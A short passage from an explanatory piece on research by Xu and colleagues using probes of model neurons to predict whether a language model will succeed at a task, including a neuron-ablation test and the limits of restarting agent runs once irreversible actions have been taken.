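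These predictions may reflect something the model uses. When Xu and colleagues switched off the 1% of neurons in a layer that mattered most to the first probe, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Switching off random neurons instead left it at 74.6%. But the neurons could matter for reasons unrelated to predicting success, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. They tested the probes on tasks such as mathematics, short programs and factual questions, not on agents that take many actions.

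For such agents, developers could instead restart a run many times from the same step and count the successes, provided they can restore everything to its earlier state. They can't do that if the agent has already sent an email or bought something.
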